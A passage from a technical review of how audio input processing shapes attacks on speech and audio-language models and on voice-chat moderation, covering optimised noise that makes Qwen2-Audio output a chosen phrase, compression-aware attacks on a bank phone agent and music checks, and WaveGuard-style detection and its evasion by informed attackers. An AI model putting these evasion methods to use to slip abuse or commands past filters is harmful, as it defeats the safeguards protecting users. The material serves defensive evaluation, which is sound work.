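Finally, feature extraction converts the samples into the model's input. A spectrogram records how much energy each frequency band contains and drops the exact alignment of the waves, so flipping the sign of every sample doesn't change it. Most speech models use the logarithm of the energy, which makes them sensitive to faint hiss in pauses. On that scale, the step from near silence to faint hiss can be as large as the step from a whisper to a shout.

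Noise can also damage the tokens that some models take as input. Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, compared the tokens that 13 neural codecs produced from clean and noisy speech. White noise and recorded everyday noise tended to damage the tokens in different ways, which the researchers call collapse and explosion, and the damage also depended on the codec's design. They did not test moderation, but results with white noise may not reliably predict how well a token-based model moderates speech from a busy street.

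### Where the change enters

Travers and colleagues studied speaker identification, in which software decides who is talking. They point out that an attacker could alter the sound in the room, the digital recording, or the spectrogram that the model receives. Many experiments alter the spectrogram because the mathematics is easier there.

Experiments that change the spectrogram directly make a much stronger assumption about the attacker's access. Anyone can add noise to a recording, but to change the spectrogram an attacker needs access to the company's server, or a service in which the user's own app computes the spectrogram and sends it in. The change also comes after resampling and compression, which could have filtered or blurred it, so a change that works in the experiment may fail when it is made to the audio itself.

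Adding an independent random number to every cell of a spectrogram may produce a result that doesn't correspond to any sound. Neighbouring frames of a typical spectrogram share 60% of their samples, so real noise affects both in related ways.

Travers and colleagues used a similar inconsistency to detect attacks. The full frequency spectrum of any real sound has two mirror-image halves. Many programs keep only one half, but one of the systems they tested kept both, and the usual attacks on its spectrograms broke this symmetry. A one-line check caught every such attack. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but only with a larger change and more computation.

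Travers and colleagues also tested whether filtering the recording itself would counter a query-based attack from earlier work, which confined its noise to the band from 7 to 8 kHz, where people hear less well. They ran the attack on 150 recordings, using a model that had to choose between 2,484 speakers. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy had fallen from about 94% to 31.3%. Filtering out frequencies above 7 kHz brought it back to 79.3%, and with a 6.5 kHz filter, it was 92%. Many recording devices already contain such a filter. However, the attack was not designed to get around it, and an attacker who took the filter into account could use lower frequencies, although the noise would be easier to hear.

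Noise computed for one pipeline had to be 10 to 100 times as large to work on a pipeline with different processing. The pipelines also contained different models, so the processing explains only part of the difference. Travers and colleagues saved the altered clips as uncompressed 16 kHz files, the most favourable format for the attacker. Compression would probably have widened the gap.

Testers of commercial services usually can't see how the audio is processed before it reaches the model, so they have to infer this from the results. Hughes and colleagues suspected filtering in their repeated-attempt experiment because the temperature setting mattered more for speech than for text. If filtering removes part of each alteration, many of the 7,200 files reach the model as nearly the same input, and the remaining variety in the responses has to come from the model's own randomness.

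This evidence is indirect, since audio and text requests differ in other ways. Any filtering must have been incomplete, because tiny differences between recordings that sounded identical still changed the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The success rates from that experiment therefore reflect each service's model and input processing together, and the model alone might do better or worse.

### Attacks that anticipate processing

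Optimised noise is tuned precisely to the model, so processing should weaken it more than random noise. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. With access to the model's parameters, they computed a sound that made it output "Hey Qwen". They played the sound through a laptop's speaker and recorded it on a phone. Noise computed without allowing for playback and re-recording never worked afterwards, while noise computed to allow for them worked every time.

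They then applied types of processing that the sound had not been prepared to withstand. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model still produced the phrase.

| Processing | Original file | Re-recorded sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Sampling rate changed by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Sampling rate changed by a factor of 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise removal at 75% strength or less | 100 | 100 |
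| Noise removal at full strength | 70 | 0 |
| Neural codec, 12 kilobits per second or less | 0 | 0 |
| Neural codec, 24 kilobits per second | 50 | 0 |

The original and the re-recording seemed equally strong without processing, but tests with processing showed that the re-recording was much closer to failing. The neural codec was the best defence, while noise removal did little below full strength. All the figures come from one phrase and ten answers per condition, so the percentages could be quite different for another phrase.

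Sadasivan and colleagues also compared random and optimised noise of similar size on 2,000 short speech clips. With the quieter noise, the word error rate was 21% for random noise and 28% for optimised noise. With noise ten times as large, the rate rose to 55% for optimised noise but, oddly, stayed at 21% for random noise. The researchers counted any difference from the model's transcript of the clean clip as an error, and the model sometimes added words such as "The transcript is". Much of the 21% may come from such differences in wording. Transcribing the clean clips twice and comparing the results would have shown how much.

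Results like those with the neural codec led some researchers to regard compression as a defence. Roh and colleagues tested whether it still works when the attacker expects it. In one experiment, an audio-language model judged whether a piece of music was AI-generated, and the attacker tried to make it answer that a human had made the music. An attack that ignored compression succeeded on 100% of uncompressed clips, but on none after Opus compression at 32 kilobits per second (kbps) or less. An attack that anticipated compression succeeded on 97.5% of uncompressed clips and on up to 60% of clips compressed at those bitrates.

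The next table gives the results on another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, for the attack that accounted for compression. Success is the percentage of the model's answers that contained the attacker's exact words. The attacker altered speech in the first two tasks and music in the last two.

| Compression | Bank's phone agent | Job interview | AI-music check | Copyright check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
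| Opus, 16 kbps | 36.0 | 48.0 | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 62.0 | 76.0 | 47.5 | 64.4 |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 76.0 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 93.3 |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 80.0 | 84.0 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 54.0 | 80.0 | 42.5 | 55.6 |

The researchers prepared the attack only for Opus, but it also survived MP3 well. AAC weakened it more, and on the other two models they tested, AAC cut the attack's success rate on the bank task to 2% or less. An operator can't assume that all codecs protect equally at the same bitrate.

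Attacks had to anticipate compression, but that alone wasn't enough. When Roh and colleagues prepared ordinary sample-by-sample noise for Opus in the same way, it succeeded on at most 26% of the bank calls to Qwen2-Audio, while their own attack succeeded on 80–88%. Their attack had 88% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs preserve most detail, compared with 70% for the ordinary noise.

The attack is seriously limited because it requires the target model's parameters and because a sound computed for one of the three models did not work on the other two. The signal-to-noise ratio in the comparison was about 5.8 dB, which means the noise had about half the amplitude of the speech. Listeners would certainly notice it, although an automatic estimate of the speech's intelligibility was still about 0.90 out of 1.

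Random changes survive compression without being designed to. Background chatter, like other speech, has most of its energy at low frequencies, so a codec preserves it along with the target voice. A codec also preserves changes in speed or pitch, because they are part of the voice itself. Compression will therefore protect a filter from some optimised noise but do little against the everyday changes that are more common in voice chat.

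### Processing as a defence

An operator can also process audio deliberately to expose an attack. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each clip twice, once as it arrived and once after processing. Processing should barely change the transcript of ordinary speech, but it may stop noise optimised to mislead the transcriber from working. If the two transcripts differ by more than a set proportion of their characters, the system treats the clip as an attack.

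The tests covered five kinds of processing. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples to fewer levels, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. The fourth converts the sound to a spectrogram and reconstructs the sound from it. The fifth, linear predictive coding, describes each short stretch of speech by the approximate shape of the speaker's vocal tract and rebuilds the speech from that description.

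The table shows the percentage of clips that the system correctly classified as attacks or ordinary speech, so guessing would score 50. The first column covers three attacks that make the recogniser write a chosen phrase, and the second covers one reusable sound that garbles any transcript. In the last two columns, the attacker knows the defence and has the recogniser's parameters. The attacker can change each audio sample by up to eight times as much in the last column as in the one before.

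| Processing | Chosen phrase, attacker unaware | Reusable sound, attacker unaware | Attacker aware, low limit | Attacker aware, high limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100 | 88 | 50 | – |
| Fewer levels | 95–99 | 88 | 50 | – |
| Weaker low and high frequencies | 99.5–100 | 86 | 50 | – |
| Spectrogram | 100 | 92 | 95.5 | 50 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100 | 83 | 86 | 50 |

Almost any processing worked against attackers who didn't expect it, but the three simple methods failed completely against an attacker who knew about them. When the audio was quantized to fewer levels, the altered clips gave more consistent transcripts than ordinary speech did, so a system that flags inconsistent transcripts would have been less likely to flag them.

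The spectrogram and linear predictive coding resisted attack better because they keep mainly the information that matters for speech. An attacker's noise has to resemble speech to get through them, which makes it louder. Its peaks had to be about 27 to 30 times as high as for an undefended recogniser, only 15 to 17 dB below the peaks of the speech. People would hear that clearly, but someone who wants to get abuse past a filter may not mind, as long as the words stay intelligible.

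The attacker in these tests also had to make both transcripts contain one exact phrase, which is harder than evading a moderation filter, where the two transcripts only need to be similar and harmless. The 95.5% is therefore probably too high for moderation. However, Hussain and colleagues may have made the defence look weaker by giving the attacker the random numbers it used for linear predictive coding, which an operator could keep secret. They used only 100 recordings and ran the tests against informed attackers on DeepSpeech, a recogniser much older than those in use today.

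Informed attackers have defeated other defences of this kind. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier defence that transcribed the first part of a clip separately and compared that transcript with the beginning of the full one. Its designers tested it against attackers who knew roughly how it worked, but a later attack got past it every time.

WaveGuard didn't test random changes, and its method is also poorly suited to them. If steady noise leads a recogniser to write "crown" for "clown", it may well write "crown" again after the audio is processed. The two transcripts would then match, and the system would miss the insult. An innocent player in a noisy room may get two different transcripts because the speech is hard to recognise, and the system would flag that player.

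It might work better to run the text filter on transcripts from before and after processing, and flag the clip if either contains abuse. Processing sometimes recovers the original words. In one attack that made "this is no place for you" come out as "hey google", four of the five processing methods restored the original sentence exactly. None of the five did so for a version of the attack designed to work despite echo. Rounding the samples left most of the attacker's command in place, and the other four methods produced mostly nonsense. If each transcript has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate would be between 1% and 2%. Processing took less than a second per clip, but the second transcription took about 2.5 seconds of computing time, the same as the first. Nobody appears to have measured how many randomly altered insults would be caught by checking both transcripts.

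### Rankings change with the processing

Choosing a filter by its accuracy on clean recordings can go badly wrong, as Lysikova and colleagues show. They ran nine detectors of synthetic voices on Russian speech, first unaltered and then with noise, echo, various codecs and combinations of these. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses synthetic voices at the same rate as it flags real ones. A detector with a rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the error rates for five of the nine, in per cent.

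| Detector | Unaltered | MP3 | Opus at 8 kHz | Noise | Echo | Noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCM-ADD | 14.3 | 18.7 | 40.4 | 29.2 | 45.6 | 51.1 |
| Arena-1B | 18.8 | 19.1 | 20.8 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Arena-500M | 19.9 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 33.1 | 36.5 |
| Res2TCNGuard | 37.3 | 32.2 | 29.3 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 |

TCM-ADD was the best of the nine detectors on unaltered recordings but the second worst when noise and echo were combined. Res2TCNGuard moved from last to first because its error rate stayed at about a third while the others' rose above that. TCM-ADD tied for first with noise alone, so a tester who tried only noise would have chosen a detector that does poorly when echo is added.

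The effect of one step can also depend on which others are applied. Opus compression at 8 kHz raised TCM-ADD's error rate from 29.2% to 51.2% on noisy speech but lowered it from 51.1% to 37.9% on speech with both noise and echo, which testing each step separately would not have predicted.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance or to the choice of recordings. Each altered condition used its own sample of 3,000 clips, while the unaltered test used the full collection, which may be why Res2TCNGuard seems to improve when noise is added. Another detector, not in the table, had an error rate of 22% on unaltered clips and about 48% with every codec, even MP3, which barely affected some other detectors. That looks more like a fault in the test than a real weakness. Detectors of synthetic voices rely on faint traces that codecs easily erase. Moderation filters depend more on the words,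 so their rankings may change less.

### What a result must state about its input path

Interpreting a miss rate for "noise at 15 dB" requires knowing the sampling rate at which the tester added the noise and the frequency range over which they measured its level. For white noise, omitting these details makes the level uncertain by nearly 5 dB. A test report should also give the number of channels, the file's format and bitrate, and, in order, every step between the alteration and the model. If the tester skipped a step that the live service uses, such as speech detection, the result applies only to the model.

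When testing a commercial service, the tester may know only what they uploaded and when. They should then report that the rest of the processing path is unknown, though they can still look for its effects by sending the same clip at two sampling rates or with the voice in different channels. In a test of optimised noise, the report should also state whether the attacker knew about the processing, because that knowledge alone reduced WaveGuard's simplest methods from near-perfect detection to chance level.

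Clean clips have to go through the same resampling, compression and other processing as the altered ones. Suppose a filter flags 100 uncompressed clips. After compression it misses 10 of them, and after noise and compression it misses 15. A tester who never compressed the clean clips would blame the noise for all 15, when compression alone accounts for 10. It is fairer to compress the clean clips first, keep the 90 that the filter still flags, and count how many of those it misses with both noise and compression.

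Listeners should judge the version that other users receive, which in voice chat is the sound after the player's device has compressed it. If compression has made an insult unintelligible to the other players as well, the filter made no error in letting it pass.
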